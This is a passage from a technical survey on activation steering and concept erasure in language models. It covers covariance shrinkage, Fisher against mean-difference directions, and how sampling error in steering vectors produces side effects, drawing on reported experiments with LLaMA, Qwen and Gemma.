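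Nonlinear shrinkage avoids the problem even with Frobenius loss, because it can raise the unseen variances without lowering the dominant one. In the example, the ideal corrected variances would be about 1 for the unseen directions and about 4,092 for the dominant one. The standard method therefore fails because it combines Frobenius loss with a single weight for all directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, though, even nonlinear shrinkage has to give all the unseen directions the same variance, since the sample contains no information that distinguishes them.

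### Choosing α on held-out data

Before Ledoit and Wolf's formula, users normally chose α by cross-validation, which is still a good option for erasure. The user computes Σ̂ on part of the data, tries a range of α values, and keeps the one that works best on the rest. Bartz and Müller say the main drawback is the long computing time. But every Σ̂_α has the same eigenvectors, so one eigendecomposition per split is enough for all values of α.

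The α chosen on held-out data depends on the loss used. Squared error against a held-out covariance matrix would tend to give the same small α as the formula, because both use Frobenius loss. The Gaussian log-likelihood of held-out activations is more suitable, because it penalises relative errors. A direction with an estimated variance s and a true variance t contributes log(s) + t/s to the loss. For an unseen direction in the example, where t is 1, this is about 95 if s is 0.01 and 1 if s is correct. Minimising the total over all directions gives an α of about 0.5.

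For an eraser, a user can also measure the within-class part of the edit itself. The steps are:

- compute δ̂ and the reading direction v̂ = Σ̂_α⁻¹δ̂ on the fitting part
- score the held-out activations along v̂
- choose the α with the smallest within-class variance of these scores, divided by (v̂ᵀδ̂)²

This requires only the variance of one number per activation, not another covariance matrix. With 200 independent held-out examples, a variance estimate has a standard error of about 10%, whatever the dimension. Comparisons between values of α are usually even more precise, because every value is evaluated on the same held-out examples.

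The cross-validation split should keep all tokens from the same document together, which accounts for their correlation without having to estimate it. The formulas for α assume independent examples, so they shrink too little when tokens are correlated. In the earlier example, 50,000 tokens from 100 documents gave about as precise a variance estimate as 8,300 independent tokens would, so a formula that used n = 50,000 would give an α about six times too small.

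Leakage to a newly trained linear classifier depends only on δ̂, apart from the effects of the classifier's regularisation, so it isn't a useful criterion for choosing α. The choice of α does matter for the model's later layers, which stay fixed. If those are the concern, the user can measure how much of the held-out mean difference remains after erasure and weigh it against the size of the edit.

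### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

With an eraser fitted on 1,000 examples, the best linear classifier has an AUROC of about 0.96, as calculated earlier. No choice of α lowers this, because the leakage comes from the error in δ̂. Shrinkage is therefore most useful when δ̂ is already accurate, or when small edits matter more than complete erasure.

Linear and nonlinear shrinkage also leave every eigenvector unchanged. Linear shrinkage preserves the order of the eigenvalues, so the top eigenvector and the span of the top k are the same for any α below 1. It therefore doesn't improve principal-component steering or hard projections onto leading directions. If estimation error has mixed two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues, shrinkage reduces the effect on the inverse but doesn't separate them.

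Covariance-matching steering needs shrinkage to make the source covariance invertible, but shrinkage can make the two classes' estimated covariances differ even when the true ones are the same. Suppose the true covariances are equal, and there are 900 examples in the source class and 100 in the target class. When α is small, it is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the minimum variance that shrinkage gives every direction is about nine times as high for the target class. In directions that neither sample covers, the map would stretch activations by a factor of about three, although the correct map only shifts them. Using the same α for both classes removes most of this stretching. In directions that the samples do cover, the two estimates still differ by chance, and the map rescales activations to match those differences.

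## With few examples, should a steering direction use the covariance at all?

With fewer labelled examples than dimensions, the evidence best supports steering along the mean difference δ̂ or a direction close to it. The covariance still helps to detect the concept, and therefore to decide when and how strongly to steer. It is less clear whether δ̂ steers better because the covariance estimate is too poor or because Σ⁻¹δ would be the wrong direction even if Σ were known exactly.

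### What the covariance is worth to a classifier

When Σ is known, the classes are D standard deviations apart along the Fisher direction and D/√K standard deviations apart along the mean difference. K is the factor by which orthogonal projection enlarged the within-class part of an edit.

A direction computed from a sample does worse. For n above d and Gaussian classes of equal size, combining the earlier results for Σ̂⁻¹ and δ̂ gives a separation on new examples of

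D²√(1 − γ) / √(D² + 4γ).

The factor 1 − γ comes from error in the covariance, and 4γ comes from error in the mean difference. The table applies this to d = 4,096 and D = 3. All entries are calculated, and those for δ treat δ as known.

| Direction | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|
| Σ⁻¹δ, known exactly | 0.98 |
| Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ from 40,960 examples | 0.98 |
| Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ from 8,192 examples | 0.91 |
| Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ from 4,500 examples | 0.70 |
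| δ, if K = 2 | 0.93 |
| δ, if K = 10 | 0.75 |

Under this model, the estimated Fisher direction overtakes the mean difference at about 10,000 examples when K is 2 and about 4,800 when K is 10.

The statisticians Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina published the classical result on this problem in 2004. They proved that if d grows faster than n, the Fisher rule with a pseudo-inverse can end up no better than a coin flip, even when the classes are well separated. A rule that ignores all correlations, and only divides each coordinate of δ̂ by that coordinate's variance, avoids this. If the means are accurate enough, it keeps at least a share

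2√q / (1 + q)

of the best possible separation, where q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The share is 80% for q = 4 but only 20% for q = 100, so the guarantee is weak for strongly correlated activations. The mean difference obeys the same bound if q refers to the eigenvalues of Σ.

Regularisation is a compromise between using the whole covariance and ignoring it. It replaces Σ̂⁻¹ with (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the constant that earlier sections called κ. El Karoui and Kösters, in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results*, work out how this matrix behaves when d and n are both large. For a fixed vector v,

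vᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹v ≈ vᵀ(gΣ + λI)⁻¹v,

where g is a number below 1 that approaches 1 as n grows relative to d. Apart from random scatter, the estimated matrix therefore acts like the true covariance with a larger constant, λ/g, added to it.

For the power-law spectrum used earlier and 1,000 examples, setting λ to the average variance per dimension effectively adds about 3.3 times that variance to the true covariance. Even as λ shrinks to zero, the effective constant stays at about twice the average variance, so no choice of λ gives a direction close to Σ⁻¹δ with so few examples. If the examples also differ in length more than Gaussian vectors would, g is smaller and the effective constant is larger. El Karoui and Kösters stress this sensitivity because vectors in standard random-matrix models have nearly equal lengths.

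### Probing and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well directions between these extremes detect a concept and how well they steer. They used the family

w_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂,

rescaled to length one. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ makes more use of the covariance. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and several thousand in Gemma-3-12B. (The third model was Qwen3.5-9B.) At λ = τ the direction is the same as with a shrinkage weight α of 0.5, and at 10τ it is the same as with 0.91. They tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, as well as δ̂ itself.

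The truthfulness directions came from 2,944 true and false answers to 408 questions, and the sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews. Both samples have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Answers to the same question resemble one another, so the truthfulness sample may provide little more information than 408 independent examples would.

Sadeghi and Becker then used each direction on new questions and reviews, both as a probe, by scoring activations along it, and as a steering vector, by adding it to the activations. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the increase in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and for sentiment as the increase in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

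Stronger steering usually has more of the intended effect but also disturbs the model more, so all directions were compared at the same side effect. The side effect was measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The allowed divergence was small, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

The table's ranges for λ include every value indistinguishable from the best in the data. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ, relative to that of δ̂.

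| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
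| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. The mean difference was a much worse probe than the best probing direction, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. Converted to standard deviations, these AUROCs imply that K is between about 2 and 60, with the highest values in Gemma. Using the covariance therefore improves detection a great deal, even when it is estimated from fewer examples than dimensions.

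For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as δ̂, and no direction steered clearly better than δ̂. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ̂, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than δ̂. Sadeghi and Becker chose that direction on half of the held-out data and measured its gain on the other half, so the gain isn't a result of choosing whichever direction happened to do best on the same data.

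However, much of the sentiment gain depended on a mismatch between the texts used to fit the directions and those used for steering. The directions came from activations at the end of a 120-word extract, but steering acted at the end of a prompt with only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as δ̂. The matched prompts were also shorter and slightly harder to classify, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

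For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts made the direction at λ = τ look better than δ̂, mostly because δ̂ became weaker. Without the instruction at the start of the original prompt, the effect of δ̂ fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

The order of the two optima was more robust than their exact positions. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where δ̂ hardly affected truthfulness. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, the order also held in the four cases they could compare. With budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or above.

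Whether an intermediate direction beats δ̂ is much less settled. In the layer sweep, which used the unmatched texts, an intermediate direction beat δ̂ for sentiment at every layer where δ̂ steered. For truthfulness, one beat δ̂ at some layers of each model, including several where δ̂ had little effect.

The difference was smaller for a third concept, whether the model fails to answer a factual question correctly. In LLaMA, steering toward "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain wrong answers by 32 percentage points along the best probe and by 44 along δ̂. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions did about equally well.

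### Directions from trained classifiers

Many users take a steering direction from a trained linear classifier instead of computing it with a formula. In Im and Li's comparison, the mean difference also beat the classifier's direction on all seven behaviours. For refusal, the average probability of the intended answer was 88% with the mean difference and 79% with the classifier. For self-awareness, the averages were 65% and 40%.

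How far a classifier's direction is from δ̂ depends on how the classifier is trained. The first gradient step from zero points in nearly the same direction as δ̂, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps the direction close to δ̂. With fewer examples than dimensions and almost no penalty, a logistic classifier approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes in the sample.

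Logistic-regression and mean-difference directions are often nearly the same in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between them for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama. The average was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. Comparing a probe with the mean difference therefore means little without reporting how strongly the probe was regularised.

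Regularisation alone guarantees some agreement between the steering direction and the mean difference δ. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes that adding a multiple of the identity brings the largest and smallest eigenvalues closer in relative terms. The bound 2√q/(1 + q) also applies to the cosine between the regularised direction and δ. For the power-law spectrum, that cosine is at least 0.19 at λ = τ, 0.49 at 10τ and 0.91 at 100τ. If a model had such a spectrum and steering worked best at λ = 100τ, the best direction would be within 25° of δ.

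### Wrong direction or noisy estimate?

One explanation is that Σ⁻¹δ is the wrong direction to push in, even if it is estimated perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker base this on an argument that Stefan Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 about classifiers for brain recordings. A classifier's weights show how to measure a signal, which can differ from how the signal changes the data. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers that change, and for the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ, this gives a multiple of δ.

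In the eight-example case, the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −1). The negative weight only cancels noise, but pushing an activation along this direction also lowers its second coordinate. A push of length 4 moves the activation by about (2.8, −2.8), which is only 71% as far along δ as a push of the same length along δ itself.

This argument isn't conclusive, because the effect of a push depends on what the later layers respond to. Suppose they also compute the first coordinate minus the second. The push along (1, −1) raises that difference by 5.7, while the push along δ raises it by 4. The Fisher direction is then better if the side effect depends only on the length of the push, but δ is better (4 versus 3.6) if the side effect depends on how unusual the push is relative to normal variation, measured by vᵀΣ⁻¹v for a push v.

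Sadeghi and Becker's measurements suggest that the models respond mainly to the part of the push that lies along δ̂. At λ = τ, the cosine between w_λ and δ̂ was 0.25 to 0.46. These directions caused less disturbance per unit of length, so the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as along δ̂, but the extra length did not make up for the low cosine. A prediction based only on the cosine and the permitted length correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured steering effects across the family of directions. The prediction was too low for Gemma, whose δ̂ has a large component that affects neither probing nor steering, and for the sentiment gains of intermediate directions in LLaMA and Qwen.

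In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.60, close to chance, but steering along it still changed the answers. Variation unrelated to truthfulness adds noise to scores along this direction, but doesn't stop steering from working.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A direction can be mapped either as a displacement of the activation or as a way of measuring it. In all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the mean difference steered better when it was mapped as a displacement. This is expected if δ̂ describes a change in the activation and a probe describes a measurement of it.

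The other explanation is that the inverse covariance is too noisy when n is below d. The high AUROC of the probes doesn't rule this out, because probing and steering are sensitive to different errors. Suppose half the squared length of w_λ consists of random error in directions with a hundredth of the variance of the rest. This error contributes only about 1% of the variance of the scores, so it barely affects the probe. But when w_λ is scaled to a fixed length for steering, the error makes the useful part of the push 29% shorter. Errors of this kind are likely because the inverse gives low-variance directions the most weight.

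Both true covariance structure and estimation error lower the cosine between w_λ and δ̂, so the cosine prediction can't distinguish between the explanations. The matched-text control is more informative. With the same number of reviews, the relative effect at λ = τ fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in LLaMA and from 0.79 to 0.34 in Qwen. A small sample alone can't explain such large drops, though the different texts may also have made the estimates noisier.

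Two results from other methods suggest that noise plays a part. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted Fisher directions on 200 examples in thousands of dimensions, and these rarely beat the mean difference. DynaSteer fitted its Fisher directions in 128 dimensions, and they consistently beat the mean difference. This is weak evidence, because the studies also differ in their tasks and in where they intervene.

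Repeating the experiment with n far above d would separate the explanations. Ideally, it would keep δ̂ fixed and estimate Σ̂ from increasingly large samples, up to 10 or 50 examples per dimension. If noise is the main problem, the best λ for steering should fall as n grows, and the Fisher end of the family should come to steer as well as δ̂. If Σ⁻¹δ is the wrong direction, probing should improve at small λ, but steering should still work best at large λ. This would be feasible for sentiment because the review dataset contains more than half a million labelled reviews, but TruthfulQA, the source of the truthfulness data, has only 817 questions.

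### Matching two covariances

Covariance-matching steering needs more data than the Fisher direction because it estimates a separate covariance for each class, each from half the examples. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that adding a mean difference implicitly assumes the two covariances are equal.

The effect of estimation error on that map is easiest to calculate when the true covariances are equal, so that the correct map only shifts activations. If activations also vary equally in every direction and n is much larger than d, errors in the two sample covariances move activations by a mean squared distance of about d²/n, in units of the variance per direction. Error in the mean difference adds only 4d/n. With d = 768, the covariance errors therefore add about 190 times as much squared distance as the error in the mean difference. Their contribution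 is a fraction d/n of the total variance within a class, or 10% at ten examples per dimension and 1% at a hundred.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering directly. In one experiment, they predicted people's professions from short biographies and measured bias as the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognises a profession. In another, they steered GPT-2 large away from toxic text.

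| Measure | Unmodified | Mean shift | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Probability of toxic output, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 large | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariances reduced bias and toxicity more than the mean shift did in every row. In the profession task, its accuracy was 1 to 1.5 percentage points lower than the mean shift's, but it removed gender clusters that the mean shift left behind. After matching, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance. In a third experiment, on dialect bias in sentiment classification, the two methods did equally well.

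The conditions were favourable for estimating covariances. The biography dataset has nearly 400,000 entries, and Singh and colleagues first reduced the Llama 2 activations to 768 dimensions, so each class probably had more than a hundred examples per dimension. The toxicity data were scarcer. The public training set has about 15,000 toxic comments, so a balanced sample has at most 12 examples per dimension for each class. The extra reduction in toxicity also came with higher perplexity, and a stronger mean shift might have achieved a similar trade-off. None of these results shows that covariance matching would help with a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions.

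Users with less data can apply the map in fewer dimensions. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it this way to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't in an image. They collect activations for 5,000 pairs of accurate and hallucinated descriptions, shrink both covariances, and then match the two distributions within a small subspace. This reduced the share of captions with hallucinated objects by 14% to 47% relative to the unmodified models. The subspace contains the leading directions of the hallucinated activations, after removing any overlap with the leading directions of the accurate activations. Sampling error alone would make the two sets of directions differ, so the method still needs a sample large enough for the leading directions to be stable.

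Another option is to match only the variance of each coordinate, much as Bickel and Levina's rule ignores correlations. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026), which adapts classifiers to new data, uses a full covariance map when a batch has at least twice as many examples as dimensions, and the variances alone otherwise. That threshold is lenient, because at that ratio, by the earlier formula, scores from an inverted covariance correlate at only 0.71 with the correct ones.

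Linear-AcT, one of the baselines that Xenos and colleagues tested, also fits a separate scale and shift for each coordinate. On emotions, it did worse than the mean difference in all three models, for example 50.0 against 58.6 out of 100 in Llama. On personality traits, it did better in two models and about equally well in the third. Linear-AcT also intervenes at several layers instead of one, so the variances may not explain these differences.

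Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that matching population statistics doesn't guarantee that a particular activation ends up where it would have been if the concept had been different. This objection applies with any amount of data.

### Using the covariance without inverting it

Xenos and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a covariance can improve a steering direction. They subtract the average of all the concept means in the dataset from one concept's mean. They keep only the part of this difference that lies in directions where activations vary more for this concept than for the others. The method finds these directions as leading eigenvectors, so it never divides by a small, badly estimated variance.

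On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended steering tasks, it scored 75% to 151% higher than the plain mean difference. Much of this gain comes from the filter, which added 0.28 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 2 when applied to the plain mean difference alone. In another test, about 90% of the training examples came from a single topic. The unfiltered direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction and lost 46% of its score, while the filtered one had a cosine of 0.07 and lost 12%.

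Here the covariances correct a bias in δ that more examples of the same kind would not remove. The method needs activations for other concepts, although five to ten other concepts provided most of the benefit. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that their covariance estimates can be unreliable when each concept has very few examples. They also tuned the number of directions and the strength of the contrast separately for each concept. With both settings fixed, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 comparisons.

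A user can also keep δ̂ as the steering direction and use the covariance to set how far to push each activation. LEACE does this by measuring along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracting along δ. Gaintseva and colleagues double the amount subtracted to reverse a concept instead of erasing it, so activations that leaned toward the concept then lean equally far away from it. Errors in the covariance change the size of the push but not its direction.

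Sadeghi and Becker tested a simpler version for "unknown", steering along δ̂ only on questions that the probe flagged. They compared this with steering every question at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering turned more of the uncertain wrong answers into abstentions in all three models: 29 against 25 percentage points in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. The covariance isn't always necessary for selecting the questions either. In LLaMA, selecting them by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token gained 40 points but lost slightly more correct answers.

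## How does estimation error become unintended behaviour?

Estimation error in a steering vector adds the same unwanted push to every steered activation. In an eraser, it makes the size of the edit depend on features unrelated to the concept. Small pushes in random directions usually have little effect on a language model, but larger ones can change what it writes and lower its accuracy on other tasks. A biased sample causes a different error, which more data of the same kind doesn't remove. The evidence linking sample size to side effects comes mostly from calculation, because none of the steering or erasure studies discussed here isolates that link.

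### The same wrong push at every token

By the cosine rule, a steering vector needs 13 to 102 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the true δ at the noise levels that Braun's data imply. Its off-target part is then 44% as long as the vector, because the sine of the angle between the vector and δ is 0.44. If the user increases the strength until the on-target part is as long as δ, the off-target part is 48% as long as δ.

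The off-target part depends on the sample, but once the user has fitted the vector, it is the same for every token. If each token received its own independent error, the average error over 100 tokens would be about a tenth as long as a single token's error, but a fixed error doesn't average out. In the eight-example case from the beginning, δ is (4, 0), and a sample might give δ̂ = (4, 1). Steering with this estimate raises the second coordinate of every activation by 1, or one within-class standard deviation, although the concept has no effect on that coordinate. An estimate from a different sample might lower it.

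With balanced, unpaired examples, estimation error adds a random shift along any direction chosen in advance. In units of the within-class standard deviation, this shift has a standard deviation of 2a/√n, where a is the steering strength and n is the total number of examples. That is 0.14 with 200 examples and a = 1, but 2.2 with 20 examples and a = 5, which is enough to move activations outside their normal range in many directions at once.

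In absolute terms, the shift is largest in the directions where activations vary most. For the power-law spectrum used earlier, the ten directions with the most variance account on average for 13% of the error's squared length, compared with 0.24% of the squared length of a vector pointing in a uniformly random direction.

The effect on unrelated text follows from a simple model. For small pushes, as Sadeghi and Becker note, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions with and without steering grows with the square of the strength. It is then roughly vᵀFv for a push v, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are in each direction. If the user adds aδ̂, the average side effect over possible samples of n pairs is

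a²(δᵀFδ + tr(FΣ_Δ)/n).

The first term is the side effect of a perfect vector, and the second comes from estimation error. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the error would multiply the side effect by a factor of 1 + ρ/n. For ρ = 24, the factor is 2.2 with 20 pairs and 1.12 with 200. Real models aren't equally sensitive in all directions, so the actual factor depends on whether the noisy directions are also the sensitive ones.

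A constant push can also do more damage as a conversation continues, because the model keeps reading text that it wrote while steered. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. With the plain mean difference, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%, and many replies became repetitive loops. Throughout the conversations, about half the replies expressed the intended concept. With their proposed filtered direction, the share of fluent replies fell only from 98% to 83%. This suggests that off-target components matter more over long conversations, but each method used its own steering strength, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the off-target part was sampling error.

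### What an eraser does to unrelated text

An eraser measures each activation's component along v̂ and subtracts a corresponding multiple of δ̂. For text unrelated to the concept, the multiple would ideally be zero, but ordinary variation in activations makes it nonzero even without estimation error. Suppose the unrelated activations have the labelled examples' overall mean and within-class covariance. With the true Σ⁻¹δ, the multiple then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/D, which is 0.33 for D = 3.

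Error in the covariance multiplies this variation by the square root of the distortion factor n/(n − d). With d = 4,096 and δ known, the standard deviation is 0.47 for 8,192 examples and 1.11 for 4,500. A perfect eraser moves the average example of the concept by half of δ, and it moves about 13% of unrelated inputs at least that far. The share rises to 29% when the covariance is estimated from 8,192 examples, and to 65% with 4,500.

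For half of these inputs the multiple is negative, so the eraser adds δ̂ and makes neutral text look more like the concept. A gender eraser might make the activations for one recipe look more male and those for another more female because the recipes differ in length. If the unrelated text's average activation differs from that of the labelled examples, which is likely when those examples share a template, the eraser also shifts the unrelated text's activations by a constant amount along δ̂.

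Error in δ̂ determines which other features the edit changes. Suppose an orthogonal projection uses a direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with δ, and the whole error lies along one unrelated feature. If an activation contains an amount z of that feature and none of the concept, the projection removes 0.19z of the feature and moves the activation by −0.39z along the concept direction. This shift creates a false association between the feature and the concept.

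### Errors at many layers

Steering at several layers would average out the errors if they were independent. Suppose a user adds a vector of length 1 at each of ten layers, each with a cosine of 0.9 to the target direction, and the layers pass them on unchanged. The on-target parts add up to 9, while independent errors would add up to only about 1.4, so the overall cosine would rise to 0.99.

However, users normally fit all the vectors on the same examples, whose chance peculiarities persist from layer to layer. If the errors were identical, they would add up to 4.4 and the cosine would stay at 0.9. Dividing the examples among the layers makes the errors independent, but each error grows by exactly enough to cancel the benefit.

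When erasers are applied at several layers, their edits can also amplify one another. LEACE can lengthen an activation by a factor of at most one divided by the cosine of the angle between the direction it reads and the direction it removes. If activations vary equally in all directions, a perfect eraser has a factor of 1, but using an estimated covariance raises it to 1.4 with 8,192 examples and 3.3 with 4,500. Applying the same eraser again has no further effect, so activations can keep growing across layers only if the erasers differ. Estimation noise is one reason they might. It probably wasn't the main cause of the runaway growth that Belrose and colleagues saw in some models, because they fitted their erasers on millions of tokens, but small samples would make such growth more likely.

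*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested the effect of removing the wrong direction by projecting out one random direction at every layer of an 80-layer model. The edit changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but it had little effect on how often the response pattern being measured appeared. The pattern appeared in 19 and 23 of the 50 completions, compared with 21 and 23 without the edit.

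The same study also fitted its real direction separately on two halves of its data, and the two estimates had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. If their errors were independent and equally large, each estimate had a cosine of about 0.91 with the direction they would converge to with more data. An off-target part of more than 40% of the vector's length is therefore realistic.

### How large must a random push be?

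In trained models, small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output stayed nearly the same over large regions, then changed quickly at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper with training and model size, and untrained models had no such regions.

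Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation has to move before the later layers respond. They rotated activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction, kept their length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the model. Rotating them by 20° or 30° toward a mean difference visibly changed the text. For example, the model continued a neutral opening about meeting someone by describing a person too poor to buy food.

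If the steering vector had a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, the off-target part of such a push would be 15% to 22% as long as the activation. The effect of a push that long depends heavily on its direction. The most responsive directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive, measured by the divergence in the model's predictions. Two samples of the same size can therefore produce errors of the same length with very different side effects.

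Their most relevant comparison uses "random-difference directions", each the average of 30 differences between the activations of randomly paired texts. No concept separates the two sides, so the true mean difference is zero and the average is entirely sampling error. Like the error in a steering vector, it has the covariance of real activations.

They then tested whether a mixture of two directions has to be larger than either direction alone to produce the same response. If so, the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions. They summarised the result as an exponent p. After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, p is 2 if mixtures don't have to be larger and above 2 if they do. The average was 2.42 for mean differences between real concepts and 2.05 for random-difference directions. This contrast held in all six models they tested.

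Models thus seem to respond to sampling error as a generic disturbance and not as a set of concepts. The error can still do harm, because p doesn't measure how strong the response is. The flat regions also protect less during steering than in these experiments, because the on-target push has to move the activation out of its flat region to have an effect, and from there the off-target part may change the output too.

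### Random directions as a control

Many steering studies include a random direction to check that their effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. Sadeghi and Becker included one when they tested steering toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if, in five further attempts, the model repeated it at most twice and never answered correctly. They compared the directions when each had the same side effect on unrelated sentences. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

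| Change in the answers | Direction | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions | Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Errors that became correct, where a correct answer was reachable | Mean difference | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| | Random | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The random direction produced between 6% and 30% as many abstentions on uncertain errors as the mean difference did. It also "corrected" about as many answers, although these percentages come from only 33 to 71 questions per model. Uncertain errors turned into abstentions more readily than confident ones at every strength and along every direction, including the random one. Off-target pushes are therefore most likely to change behaviour where the model was already close to choosing a different answer. Because even a random direction can change the target behaviour, a small change in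 it isn't evidence that the vector represents the concept.

Other studies found even smaller effects on the behaviour they measured. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that random pushes of matched size had no clear systematic effect on abstention as their strength increased, though this control was a single run. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could report where in a text the experimenters had added a concept vector. When random vectors of the same length replaced the concept vectors, accuracy was 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% in three models, over 180,000 trials each. The models reported a change no more often than they did on unmodified text, so asking a model is unlikely to reveal an off-target push.

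*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) has the strongest set of controls. It compared mean-difference steering at 109 settings with random directions of equal length, directions with an equal effect on unrelated prompts, and vectors fitted on the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average on the study's scale, while the average for all three controls was close to zero. Shuffling the labels removes the true difference between the classes but keeps the examples, so the shuffled-label vectors consist almost entirely of sampling error. If that error points in a different direction in each sample, we would expect its effects to average out to near zero. But a user has only one sample, and its error could still shift the behaviour either way.

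Most of the other controls draw directions uniformly from all dimensions, so they imitate estimation error poorly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) had already criticised this baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. It proposed instead the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. The control also has to measure the right outcome, because a random direction that leaves abstention unchanged might still affect accuracy, tone or topic.

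### What larger random pushes do

Random directions can change behaviour when the push is stronger. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model toward or away from story events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The fitted direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 24 and 34 points above the rate with the random direction. The study used only one random direction, so the drop may be specific to that direction. Someone who fits a steering vector once likewise sees only one sample of the estimation error.

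Steering in a random direction can also reduce a model's abilities. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tests a method that learns how strongly to steer in each context. With random directions, average accuracy over 11 tasks fell by more than 8 percentage points, whichever of three tasks the method was steering toward. When the method could choose the strength, some random directions partly succeeded at the intended task, for instance on film reviews. A direction can therefore succeed on the target task even if it is mostly wrong and damages other abilities.

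A low cosine doesn't always mean poor steering. Sadeghi and Becker mapped the "unknown" direction from Qwen into Gemma, where it had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own mean difference. It still raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one. Gemma's mean difference has a large component that hardly affects steering, so disagreement along that component does little harm. The cosine measures the size of the error, but the error's effect depends on how later layers use the directions it lies in.

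### Dataset size and steering strength

The clearest published sign that sample size affects behaviour comes from Bas and Novak, who steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. They also varied the number of contrastive examples used to fit each vector. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths and took stronger steering before text quality collapsed.

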